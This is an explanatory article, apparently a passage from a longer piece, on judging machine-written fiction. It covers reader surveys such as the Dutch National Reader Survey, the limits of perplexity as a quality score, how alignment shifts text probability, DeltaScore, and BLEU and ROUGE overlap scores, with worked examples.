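# Judging machine-written fiction: readers' ratings and the limits of automatic text scores

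## What literary quality means and why readers are asked

The evaluation of machine-written fiction is the study of how good the stories and poems written by computer programs are. Most of these programs are now language models, which have learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word. To write a story, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again, many thousands of times if the story is long. Developers need to know whether a new model writes better than the last one. Literary scholars study the same problem out of a much older interest in what makes writing good.

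Stories are hard to evaluate because they have no single correct answer. An evaluator can check whether a sum is right, or compare a translation with the original and with a professional's version. But a request for a story about a lighthouse keeper could produce any number of good stories, and the best of them might share hardly a sentence with any existing lighthouse story. For this reason, Yang and Jin (2024), in their survey of evaluation methods, *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?*, argue that evaluators should use the standards people apply to stories, as well as comparing the output with a reference text, which is a human-written text treated as the right answer.

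One way to judge the quality of machine-written fiction is to ask readers. A cheaper way is to compute an automatic score, which is a number that a fixed procedure calculates from the text without a reader. Average sentence length is a very simple example. People usually use such scores as proxies, which are easy measurements that stand in for what they want to know.

One can check whether a score is a good proxy for readers' judgement. Suppose readers rate five stories from 1 to 7, and a program scores each story between 0 and 1. The numbers in this table are invented.

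| Story | Readers' mean rating | Readers' rank | Automatic score | Rank by score | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 | 1 | 0.61 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 5.1 | 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4.4 | 3 | 0.84 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3.9 | 4 | 0.70 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 2.6 | 5 | 0.42 | 5 | 0 |

The two scales differ, so it makes more sense to compare the orders than the raw numbers. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same texts agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical), with values near 0 meaning that one order doesn't help predict the other. Spearman's rho uses the differences in rank. Their squares here add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 12, so with five stories rho is 1 − (6 × 12) / (5 × (25 − 1)) = 0.4. Kendall's tau uses pairs of stories. The two orders agree on seven of the ten pairs and disagree on three, so tau is (7 − 3) / 10, which is also 0.4 in this case.

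A rho of 0.4 could easily arise by chance with only five stories. Of the 120 possible ways to order them, 31 would give a rho at least that high, so about one random order in four does as well as this score. Only a larger set of stories could settle whether the score tracks readers' rankings. A rank correlation also doesn't show which stories were misplaced. The score in the table picks out the worst story and puts B, C and D in the right order relative to each other, but it ranks the readers' favourite fourth, which is about the worst mistake it could make for someone looking for good fiction.

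### Three things called literary quality

Before comparing a score with readers' judgement, one has to decide which judgement to use. In *Predicting Literary Quality How Perspectivist Should We Be?*, Bizzoni, Lassen and colleagues describe two camps. Some scholars regard quality as completely subjective and mostly don't try to predict it. Others pick one or two measures, such as copies sold or a prestigious prize, and treat them as close to objective quality. A workable middle position is to define literary quality as how good a group of readers judges a text to be as literature, and always to say which group. Even then, literary quality can mean at least three different things.

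Enjoyment is how much a reader liked reading the text. Researchers often estimate it from GoodReads, a website where members of the public rate books out of five.

Perceived literariness is how far a reader considers a text to be literature rather than, say, a light thriller. A reader can enjoy a book without considering it literary, and many people have found a book highly literary but tedious.

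Lasting prestige is a work's standing with the institutions that keep books in circulation long after publication, such as prize juries, universities and anthology editors. To measure it, Wu, Feldkamp Moreira and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexing Canon*, marked 745 of 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000 as canonical. They used the Norton anthologies of English and American literature, the authors most often set on college syllabuses, a publisher's classics series, and the winners and finalists of major prizes. The canonical novels had higher perplexity, meaning that language models of the GPT-2 type, from 2019, predicted their text less well. This measure of prestige is rough because the syllabus criterion goes by author, so a forgotten minor novel by a famous writer counts as canonical. Wu and colleagues also call the division into two groups artificial.

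*Measuring Literary Quality* (Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 proxies for literary quality across more than 9,000 novels, without analysing the texts. Novels that experts favoured tended to score lower on GoodReads. Novels longlisted for awards tended to score higher there, and more libraries held them. The proxies fell into two main groups, one for canonical literature and one for popular literature. Science fiction and fantasy awards were somewhat separate from both but closer to the popular group. James Joyce's *Ulysses*, a canonical novel, had about 125,000 ratings and an average of 3.75 at the time of the study, while *The Hunger Games* had over 8 million and an average above 4.3. The collection leans heavily towards American and other English-language authors, so the groupings might differ for novels from elsewhere.

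One of these senses mostly doesn't apply to machine-written fiction, because a story that a model produced last week is not on any syllabus and has no decades-long record of reprints. For now, evaluators can do little more than ask people whether they enjoyed the story and whether it strikes them as literature.

### The Dutch National Reader Survey

The largest attempt to ask ordinary readers such questions was about novels written by people. In *Literary quality in the eye of the Dutch reader*, Koolen, van Dalen-Oskam and colleagues (2020) report on the National Reader Survey, which they ran online in the Netherlands in 2013. The survey was for a project called The Riddle of Literary Quality, which aimed to find out whether features of a text correlate with readers' opinions of it.

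Respondents saw a list of 401 recent novels, some Dutch and some translated, which the researchers had chosen mainly because they sold well. They ticked the ones they had read and rated up to seven at a time for how good and how literary they were, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers deliberately did not define "literary". Respondents could also rate books they had not read but had an opinion about, and most explained one of their ratings in their own words. The 13,784 people who finished the survey were not representative of the country, since over 70 per cent had higher education, a similar share were women, and the fiction readers among them read 28.5 books a year on average.

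Koolen and colleagues found more agreement than they had expected about which novels were of high literary quality and which were not. Agreement was strongest about the highest-rated novels. Julian Barnes's *The Sense of an Ending* had a mean literariness of 6.6, and the standard deviation, which measures how far ratings spread from the mean, was only 0.59. For Emma Donoghue's *Room*, with a mean of 5.4, it was 1.19, about twice as large. Averages can still hide outright disagreement between individuals. Tatiana de Rosnay's *Sarah's Key*, the novel that most respondents had read, averaged 4.7. Some gave it a 7 and praised its interwoven storylines, while at least one gave it a 1 and called it a cliché.

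Later papers often cite the survey for a stronger claim. Feldkamp and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both say it found more agreement about how literary novels are than about how enjoyable they are. This is partly right, with two qualifications. The second scale was about how good a novel was, which is close to enjoyment but not the same. Respondents had also mostly chosen books they expected to like, so the ratings for overall quality bunched together. Literary novels, suspense and romance averaged 5.81, 5.66 and 5.27 for overall quality, but 5.44, 3.94 and 2.95 for literariness. With so little spread in overall quality, it's hard to predict which book will be rated higher than another. Genre, the author's gender and whether the book was a translation together accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in mean literariness, but only about 25 per cent of the variation in mean overall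 quality. Literariness was clearly more predictable, though part of the gap may reflect which books people choose to read.

Some of the agreement among respondents must come from common knowledge of the novels' reputations. Respondents rated novels from memory, seeing only the author's name and the title. People who had not read the most literary novels gave them roughly the same literariness ratings as people who had, and sometimes slightly higher ones. For the least literary novels, non-readers gave lower ratings than readers did. Over 4,000 respondents had an opinion about *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which came last, without having read it. The respondents' explanations are consistent with this influence of reputation. They mostly cited the text itself (style, structure, plot, deeper layers) or genre, and a novel that readers saw as a "genre" novel had little chance of a high literariness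 rating. Koolen and colleagues conclude that the social and textual factors are entwined.

A new machine-written story has no jacket or reviews, and often no obvious genre. The Dutch result is good evidence that a large group of readers can share a notion of literariness, but weaker evidence that they would agree as closely about an unfamiliar text.

### The argument for readers, and three objections

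Researchers who collect readers' judgements rarely spell out why the judgements should have the last word. The argument seems to run roughly like this:

1. The effects for which people value stories, such as suspense, amusement or pity, occur in readers.
2. No reference text defines success for a new story.
3. Researchers therefore have reason to trust an automatic score only as far as it matches the judgements of readers.

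If all this is right, someone has to ask readers, perhaps not about every story, but often enough to check the scores.

Interestingness, empathy and surprise, three of the criteria that Yang and Jin collect from earlier work, make little sense without a reader. The usual objection to relying on readers is that a story can grip a million people and still be bad. When people call a novel good, they seem to mean more than that they liked it. Kant made this point in 1790, when he described judgements of taste as subjective but made in the expectation that others ought to agree. Counting the people who liked a book therefore doesn't settle whether they ought to have liked it. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024), a study of complexity in novels, concedes that popularity, success and quality are difficult to keep apart whatever proxy is used.

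But the people who confer prestige, such as jurors, professors and anthology editors, also reach their verdicts by reading. The objection therefore affects which readers to ask and what to ask them, but it doesn't remove the need for readers. Ordinary readers also distinguish how good a book is from how literary it is when a survey lets them. The Dutch respondents gave Lee Child's thriller *61 Hours* an average of 5.9 for how good it was and 3.2 for how literary. Any survey is limited by the possibility that all present readers miss a book's merit, as happens with neglected books that a later generation rediscovers. Even then, the evidence that the book had merit all along is the judgement of those later readers. This doesn't settle whose judgement should count when groups of readers differ, as experts and the general public sometimes do.

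Yang and Jin report that the traditional scores, which count the words a story shares with a reference text, correlate poorly with readers' judgements. But if readers' ratings replace the reference text as the standard, readers' prejudices become part of that standard. In the Dutch survey, the ten novels rated most literary were all by men, and the ten rated least literary were all by women. Even after an adjustment for genre and translation, novels by men had a mean literariness rating about half a point higher. Bias is a reasonable suspicion, given how much of the rating seems to rest on reputation, but the difference does not prove it, because the adjustment could not hold the quality of the writing constant. Most of the early users of GoodReads were native speakers of English, which according to *Good Books are Complex Matters* may affect how its users value books from elsewhere.

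Researchers can look for this kind of bias and sometimes reduce it, for example by hiding the author's name or comparing groups of readers. They can also put the same questions to readers in another country. Van Dalen-Oskam's *Comparing Perceptions of Literary Quality* compares the Dutch survey with a British one of the same design, which ran from 2020 to 2022 with a list of 400 recent novels. Automatic scores would not obviously help, because a score tuned to match biased ratings picks up the same bias and makes it harder to see. I think researchers should still ask readers, but carefully.

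One objection to the claim that scores must be checked against readers' judgements is that a text's features can be studied whether or not anybody rates it. *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language* (van Cranenburgh and Bod, 2017) provides the most impressive evidence. They took a thousand sentences from each of 369 novels in the Dutch survey and trained a statistical model to predict each novel's mean literariness rating from the text alone. They tested it on novels it had not seen, and never split an author's books between training and testing, so that the model could not benefit from a familiar style. Sentence length alone accounted for 16.4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Adding four more simple measures, including the share of dialogue and the number of clichés, raised the figure to 30.0 per cent. Adding the novels' topics raised it to 52.2 per cent, and adding common word pairs,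 letter sequences and grammatical patterns raised it to 61.2 per cent.

The model predicted ratings from counts of textual features well enough to refute the idea that literary reputation has nothing to do with the words on the page, though some of its success probably comes from recognising genre, given how much the topics contributed. It still depended on readers, because it learned from their ratings. Without those ratings, nobody could have known that long sentences and few clichés were signs of literariness for this public.

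Of the ten novels with the largest prediction errors, nine were highly literary books that the model underrated. Readers gave Julian Barnes's *The Sense of an Ending* and Erwin Mortier's *While the Gods Were Sleeping* the same mean rating, 6.6. The model's prediction was 0.7 points too low for Mortier, whose sentences average 25 words, and 2.1 points too low for Barnes, whose sentences average 14. Van Cranenburgh and Bod suggest that a simple, well-crafted sentence may have few surface features that show its craft. A developer who relied on such a score to choose between stories would risk rejecting good plain prose.

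The objection still has some force when nobody is trying to rank stories. A scholar can establish how a narrator withholds information, or how often a story jumps back in time, without polling readers. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) recommend better measures of such individual attributes instead of a single benchmark for "narrative quality". These measures can describe a story in detail, but whether more of an attribute makes the story better still depends on its effect on readers.

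### Good stories and human-seeming stories

Asking readers helps only if they are asked the right question. Many early studies of machine writing had people guess whether a person or a program had written a text, and treated a wrong guess as a success for the program. This question has a correct answer, so an evaluator can simply count the mistakes, but it tests imitation rather than literary quality. Yang and Jin list "human-like" as a separate criterion from coherence or interestingness, and place it among those that matter only under particular conditions.

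Readers may notice a program's habits in a story and still enjoy it, and they may find a story by a person entirely human but dull. People wrote all 401 novels in the Dutch survey, yet the novels' mean literariness ratings ranged from 2.1 to 6.6 on a scale of 1 to 7. A model whose stories readers cannot tell from human ones might therefore be writing at the level of the highest-rated novels or the lowest-rated ones.

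## Perplexity: how it is computed and what it misses

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, token by token. It takes little computation and seems related to things readers notice in fiction, but a high score can indicate either clumsy or original prose, since both are hard to predict. Developers have often reported low perplexity as a sign of fluent writing, while some literary scholars have looked for high perplexity as a sign of distinctive writing.

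### The calculation

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score an existing text, a program feeds it to the model and records the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually followed. If the text has N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A token's surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. It is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal. By hand, it is easier to multiply the probabilities of all N tokens, divide 1 by the product and take the Nth root.

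The probabilities in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Sentence | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The rain had stopped | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.8 |
| The moon was milk | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.002 | 8.0 |
| The moon was fill | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.002 | 8.0 |

For the first sentence, the product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely words at each step. In the other two sentences, one improbable word raises the perplexity to about 8. "Milk" could be an apt metaphor in a story about a hungry child, while "fill" is a typing error for "full", but the two sentences get the same score if the model assigns both words the same probability.

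*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model gave fresh metaphors lower probabilities than familiar ones but did not clearly separate them from nonsense. The paper then compares surprisal with people's judgements of novelty for about 15,000 metaphorical words, in texts ranging from fiction to conversation. The best rank correlation was about 0.42 when the model had only the preceding words, and about 0.50 when it also had the rest of the sentence. Surprisal therefore carries some information about novelty, but a novel metaphor is not necessarily a good one.

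### From testing models to testing texts

Perplexity works very well for testing language models. The tester computes each model's perplexity on a text that none of them has seen, and the model with the lowest value predicts that text best. The test needs no raters and works on any kind of writing. It also measures what the models have learned to do, since training adjusts a model to raise the probability of its training text, which is the same as lowering its perplexity on that text. The comparison is fair as long as the models divide the text into the same tokens.

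That test compares different models on the same text, whereas an evaluator of fiction uses one model to compare different texts. Low perplexity is then taken as a sign of a good text rather than a good model, which needs a separate justification. The usual one is that a model trained on human writing should give high probability to text that resembles human writing, and that such text is more likely to be good.

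In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues compared the probability of sentences under a model with people's judgements of their quality. Quality generally rose with probability up to a point, then fell, and the most probable sentences were surprisingly bad. They call this the likelihood trap.

### Why the most probable text is dull

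*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compares text that OpenAI's GPT-2 produced with different decoding methods, which are rules for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. One method, beam search, tracks several promising continuations and looks for the most probable one overall. Given an opening about unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 with beam search wrote a sentence about a Mexican university and then repeated the university's name over and over. With tokens drawn at random according to their probabilities, it wrote about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor complaining about television reporters.

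Human continuations of web texts had a perplexity of 12.38 under GPT-2, while those generated by beam search had 1.48, which means that on average the model was choosing between fewer than two options. Text sampled at random from the model had a higher perplexity than the human text. Holtzman and colleagues therefore argue that a good decoding method should produce text with about the same perplexity as human writing, not the lowest possible. Their own method, nucleus sampling, draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. This excludes the thousands of very unlikely tokens that make a text incoherent, but keeps several choices where several are reasonable.

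The loops occur because the model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried. Once a repetition has started, a method that selects high-probability text tends to continue it. Repetition lowers perplexity for the same reason, so a story that repeats one sentence forty times can easily score better than a story with a plot.

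The most probable text is also unusual for a more general reason. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, illustrate it with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many mixed sequences that almost every real run has roughly 60 heads. The all-heads sequence has a perplexity of 1.67 per flip, and a typical one about 1.96. Human prose similarly mixes expected words with less expected ones, and a text in which every word is the most likely choice is like a run of 100 heads.

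### The expected information hypothesis

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, turned this idea into a testable claim, the expected information hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, text that people perceive as human-like has an information content close to the entropy of natural language. A text's information content is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, and a model's entropy is the average information content of the texts it produces when it draws tokens freely. A good model's entropy should approximate that of natural language. The hypothesis treats text with much less information as boring and text with much more as hard to process.

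To test this on stories, Meister and colleagues further trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on WritingPrompts, a collection of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to short prompts. They then generated stories with seven decoding methods, including beam search, nucleus sampling and unrestricted random sampling. For each method, five raters judged 200 stories, alongside the human-written story for the same prompt. For each prompt, Meister and colleagues estimated the entropy from 100 random samples and marked an interval of one standard deviation on either side of it.

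Texts inside the interval received significantly higher ratings than texts outside it. The human-written stories and the best-rated machine stories also fell inside it more often than chance would predict. The worst-rated stories mostly had too little information, which fits the looping text that Holtzman and colleagues described. The pattern held when Meister and colleagues divided information by length, so differences in story length alone didn't explain it.

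This is good evidence that text can be too predictable. There is much less evidence for the other half of the hypothesis, that text can be too unpredictable, because fewer than 5 per cent of the texts had more information than the interval allows. Nearly all the decoding methods favour probable tokens, so they rarely produced such text. Meister and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that extremely improbable text is usually incoherent. But one would expect to find both nonsense and experimental prose above the interval, and the experiment provides very little evidence of how raters would tell them apart.

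The raters scored each story from 0 to 7 for fluency and for naturalness, meaning whether the text seemed to be natural English. Neither score measures literary merit, since a complaint to a landlord can be fluent and natural. Meister and colleagues also treat being "human-like" as necessary but not sufficient for high quality. For literature, even its necessity is doubtful, because plenty of admired poetry would score badly on naturalness.

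The hypothesis also relies on comparing a story with an average. After the extra training, the model's entropy reflects what is usual in Reddit users' stories, so a text near the middle of the interval is about as predictable as a typical story of theirs. The hypothesis explains why raters rejected some machine text from 2022, but it gives no reason to prefer one fluent story to another when both fall inside the interval.

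### What alignment changes

The GPT-2 models in these experiments were trained only to predict text. Developers now give most models further training, often called alignment, which uses people's preferences to make answers more helpful or less offensive. In the usual version, a reward model learns from those preferences to score answers, and the developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from the original model.

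Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, show that this has an odd consequence for perplexity. Let p(y) be the probability of a text y under the original model, r(y) its reward, and β a number that sets how closely the aligned model must stay to the original. Under ideal alignment, the new probability q(y) is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Taking logarithms gives

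ln q(y) = ln p(y) + r(y)/β − constant

When each term is averaged over a large sample of texts from the aligned model, the average of ln q(y) settles near a fixed value, just as the share of heads settles near 60 per cent over many flips of a coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads. The average log-probability under the original model and the average reward (divided by β) must therefore add up to roughly a constant, so a sample with a higher average reward has a lower average log-probability under the original model.

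Tan and colleagues checked this with models based on Meta's Llama 2 7B, from 2023. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts under 25 settings, which differed in decoding method and in temperature, a number that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Across large samples, the correlation between average log-probability under the original model and average reward was −0.93, but across single texts the rank correlation was +0.38. Statisticians call this kind of reversal between individuals and groups Simpson's paradox. A developer who preferred lower perplexity under the original model would do somewhat better than chance when choosing between two single answers, but would tend to pick the setting with the lower reward when comparing the averages of two settings.

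"Quality" in this work is a reward model's score for helpfulness. No readers rated the texts, and the prompts did not ask for fiction, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer less probable stories from an aligned model. It does undermine the assumption that a relationship between probability and quality in single texts will also hold when comparing whole batches, as developers often do with perplexity.

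Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured the surprisal of stories written by two small open models, OLMo-2 (2024) and Zephyr (2023), at successive stages of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and the raw model of the other family scored them. After the further training, OLMo-2's stories had 7 to 9 per cent less surprisal per token and Zephyr's had 24 to 25 per cent less, which for Zephyr is a fall in perplexity from about 8.2 to about 4.9. Most of the drop came at the stage where the model learns to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, because they compared samples from a model that was already aligned, while Nik Khah and Bahreini compared models before and after the training.

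Professional writers seem to be less predictable than models. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares a writer's continuation of a story with a model's continuation of the same opening, and reports lower uncertainty for the model's version. However, the study uses the same model to write and to measure. As Nik Khah and Bahreini point out, a model assigns high probability to its own output, so part of the gap probably comes from the method. Still, their own comparison used an unrelated model for the scoring and also found that trained assistants write predictably. These results don't show that higher perplexity means better fiction.

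### The canonical novels

Wu and colleagues' comparison of canonical and other novels offers a test of that conclusion. With the smallest version of GPT-2, perplexity averaged 34.2 for the canonical novels and 28.0 for the rest. With a larger version, both averages were lower, but the canonical novels still scored higher, at 21.8 against 17.7. The difference also held when Wu and colleagues kept only one randomly chosen book per author, so it wasn't due only to a few prolific and difficult writers.

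GPT-2's training data might have included some of these novels, and a model is unusually good at predicting text it was trained on. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a third model from scratch on news articles. Its scores put the novels in nearly the same order as the other two models' scores, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.93 among the three, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result.

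The canonical novels' average perplexity was higher by about 6, a difference that is real but not large compared with the spread within each group. The standard deviation was 15.2 among the canonical novels and 9.4 among the others. Many canonical novels must therefore have lower perplexity than many forgotten ones, so a book's score is only modest help in guessing whether it is canonical.

All three models gave the highest score to James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* and the lowest to Charles Webb's *The Graduate* (about 306 and 8.9 under the smaller GPT-2). The openings show why. *Finnegans Wake* begins mid-sentence with an invented word, while *The Graduate* begins with short, plain sentences about a young man who finishes college and flies home, where his parents give a party for him. Hardly anyone would say that *Finnegans Wake* is 34 times as good as *The Graduate*, or even that most readers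 prefer it.

Other books scored high for different reasons. Joel Chandler Harris's *Nights with Uncle Remus* often reads like a fairy tale, but Harris spelled much of the dialogue to imitate dialect, and tokens such as "dey" and "fergit" are improbable in standard English. Jack Kerouac's *Doctor Sax* is full of made-up words and piles up nouns and adjectives, sometimes without a verb. Novels with high perplexity tended to have more nouns and adjectives per verb, a more varied vocabulary and longer sentences. Wu and colleagues suggest that this dense style partly explains why the canonical novels score higher.

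They also compared kinds of success, using the model trained on news. Novels on the canon lists had an average perplexity of 85.2, prize-listed novels 73.1 and bestsellers 64.1. Bestsellers were slightly more predictable than novels outside the canon, which averaged 67.9, but the spread is wide enough that this difference may not mean much. Perplexity also had weak negative correlations with the number of ratings on GoodReads (−0.23) and the number of libraries holding a book (−0.31). A publisher looking for sales would therefore favor low perplexity and a professor drawing up a syllabus would favor high perplexity, but neither rule would work very well.

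Wu and colleagues deliberately left publication date out of the analysis, although the novels run from 1880 to 2000. A model trained on recent text should predict Victorian prose less well, however good the prose is. If the canonical novels are older on average, age could account for some of the gap.

Higher perplexity does not reliably indicate better fiction, since misspelling and nonsense also raise the score and popular novels tend to have lower scores. Lower perplexity is not a reliable sign either, because looping text scores low and canonical works tend to score high. Even for short stories, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports only weak correlations between perplexity and readers' ratings, the strongest being −0.23. Preferring scores in the middle, as the expected information hypothesis might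 suggest, would avoid the worst text at both ends but would also reject *Finnegans Wake*.

### Three faults

It helps to separate the reasons why perplexity fails, because some are easier to repair than others.

**A text's perplexity depends on the model used to compute it.** *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) reports perplexities for one set of passages under several models, ranging from 28.29 with the smallest GPT-2 to 14.77 with GPT-J, a larger model from 2021. Readers therefore need to know which model produced a perplexity of 20 to interpret it. The choice matters less for ranking texts, at least among similar models, since the scores from Wu and colleagues' three models were highly correlated. But training on a different kind of text would change which wording a model predicts well. A model trained on a lot of dialect writing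 would presumably give *Uncle Remus* a much lower perplexity.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily give a better measure of how surprising a text is to people. Readers slow down at words with high surprisal under a model, so reading times can show how closely the model's surprisal resembles a person's. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reviews research in which better predictors match reading times more closely only up to about 2 billion tokens of training text. Beyond that, models become too good at predicting rare words and links between distant parts of a sentence. The first Llama models, from 2023, were trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, several hundred times as much. Momen and colleagues found that, for metaphors in ordinary texts, larger models' surprisal also matched people's judgements of novelty less well. On sentences constructed to contrast new and familiar metaphors,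 though, larger models generally did better, so the best size seems to depend on the task.

The context also affects the score. The first few tokens of any text are hard to predict because the model has little earlier text to predict them from, and in a short text they make up much of the average. Comparisons of short texts that leave out the prompt therefore partly measure length. When Nik Khah and Bahreini first scored their stories without the prompts, the one-word story "Silence" scored 6.2 units of surprisal per token, a perplexity of nearly 500. They fixed this by putting the writing prompt before each story and averaging over only the story's own tokens.

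**The score is an average over tokens.** In the example about the moon, one improbable word raised the perplexity of a four-word sentence from 2 to 8. In a 400-word story in which every other token has a probability of 0.5, the same word raises the perplexity only from 2.00 to 2.03. Readers don't average this way, and may remember a story for one line or stop trusting it after one absurd mistake. Either would barely change the score of a long text.

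Perplexity is based on an average, so it also misses how probabilities vary from token to token. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.25 each have a perplexity of 4, and so do four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125. Holtzman and colleagues showed that these probabilities vary widely in human text but stay high in text from beam search. Reporting how much surprisal varies, or where it peaks, along with the average would partly fix this.

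**Perplexity doesn't measure plot or purpose.** A token's surprisal depends on how likely the wording is, and a shocking event may be described in ordinary words. "The letter was from her husband" is easy to predict, even in a story where the husband died in the first chapter. A model with that chapter in its context might assign "husband" a somewhat lower probability, but the effect would be small and would look the same as that of an unusual adjective.

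In practice, the model often doesn't have the first chapter when it scores the last. Wu and colleagues' models could process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which is only a few pages, so the researchers moved this window through each novel in steps of 512 tokens. Newer models can process whole novels, but their scores still wouldn't show what the author was trying to do. For example, a repetition that builds dread and one caused by a decoding fault both lower the perplexity. Perplexity also wouldn't show whether the feeling in a canonical novel rises and falls in a satisfying way, which sentiment scores try to capture.

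### Damaging the text on purpose

The best reply to these criticisms is that raw probability is the wrong quantity, and that a change in probability may be more informative. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DELTASCORE*, propose damaging a story deliberately and measuring how much less probable it becomes. If s is the story, s′ the damaged copy and c the prompt or title, then

DeltaScore = ln p(s | c) − ln p(s′ | c)

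where each term is an average per token. The idea is that a good story has more to lose. Swapping letters does more harm to fluent prose than to prose that is already full of mistakes.

In an invented example, one story has an average log-probability of −2.5 per token and a second has −2.3. The second story therefore scores better on raw likelihood and perplexity. When a program shuffles the words of both stories, the averages fall to −6.5 and −5.3. DeltaScore rates the first story higher because its average fell by 4.0, compared with 3.0 for the second. The first story may have used rarer words but put them together well.

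Xie and colleagues tested this on 120 five-sentence stories and 80 longer ones based on WritingPrompts. The stories came from six systems, including GPT-3 (2020) and several older or smaller models. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, relatedness to the prompt, logic and interestingness. Separate groups of doctoral students and paid online workers rated the stories. Xie and colleagues used the students' ratings to choose their settings and kept the workers' ratings for the final comparison.

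The table gives Kendall's tau between the scores and the students' ratings of the longer stories. The probabilities came from OPT, a 2022 Meta model.

| What readers rated | Raw likelihood | DeltaScore with shuffled words |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Coherence | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Relatedness | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Logic | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Interestingness | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.16 means that the score puts about 58 per cent of pairs in the same order as the readers, and a tau of 0.32 means about 66 per cent. The improvement for interestingness is considerable, though the score still orders one pair in three wrongly. Results were similar with most of the other models and with two other kinds of damage, typing errors and words replaced with their opposites, although the opposites usually made the results worse on the five-sentence stories. In the final comparison,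 DeltaScore did better on every aspect than all the rival scores, including ratings that Xie and colleagues got by asking GPT-3.5 for them. The online workers apparently rated the same stories as the students, so this was a test with new raters more than with new texts.

The method works, but probably not for the reason that inspired it. Xie and colleagues designed a different kind of damage for each quality, and these often did badly. For interestingness, they had ChatGPT rewrite each story to make it blander. With the LLaMA model on the longer stories, the resulting score had a tau of only 0.10, compared with 0.18 for raw likelihood and 0.36 for adding typing errors. It's hard to see why sensitivity to typing errors would measure how interesting a story is.

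Xie and colleagues suggest that shuffling corrects for word frequency and length. A shuffled story contains the same words as the original, so subtracting its log-probability removes much of the penalty for rare words and leaves mostly the benefit of sensible word order. This would correct a defect of perplexity. It would also explain why one kind of damage works about equally well for measuring most qualities, and why DeltaScore reveals little about which quality a story lacks. The stories came from models of 2023 or earlier, some of which still became incoherent within a few sentences. A score that detects sensible word order is more useful for such stories than for choosing between two competent ones.

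In *Calibrated Surprise*, Zou and Xu (2026) try to account for purpose directly. They argue that a good choice in a story is improbable on its own but almost inevitable given the characters, plot and theme. Their score is the uncertainty about a choice before those constraints are known, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A random word is surprising both before and after, so it scores low. In principle, the score would distinguish the metaphor from the typing error if the model could represent the constraints well enough. Zou and Xu tested it with a small Chinese model, Qwen1.5-7B (2024), on 20 pairs, each a well-written passage and a deliberately worsened version. The score favoured the better version all 20 times, but telling a good passage from a worsened copy of itself is much easier than ranking two different stories.

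## Scores for coherence, word overlap and variety

Perplexity compares a text with a language model's predictions. Other automatic scores compare a story with a human-written one, compare the story's sentences with each other, or count how many of its phrases already exist on the web. Most can be calculated by hand for a sentence or two, so it is fairly easy to see where they go wrong.

### Overlap with a reference story

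Overlap scores count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. An n-gram is a sequence of n words. BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2001 for evaluating machine translation, usually uses sequences of up to four words, according to *N-Gram Matching Metrics*. If p₁ is the share of the text's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on, then

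BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where b is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. A repeated sequence counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. ROUGE, a 2004 score for summaries, works in the other direction. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the text.

Suppose the reference story about a lighthouse keeper begins "The keeper lit the lamp at dusk, as he had every night for thirty years." Here are two other invented openings.

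| Opening | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody warned Marta how quiet the sea gets before a ship goes down. | 0 | 0.07 |
| The keeper lit the lamp at dusk, as the lamp had lit the keeper. | 0.49 | 0.60 |

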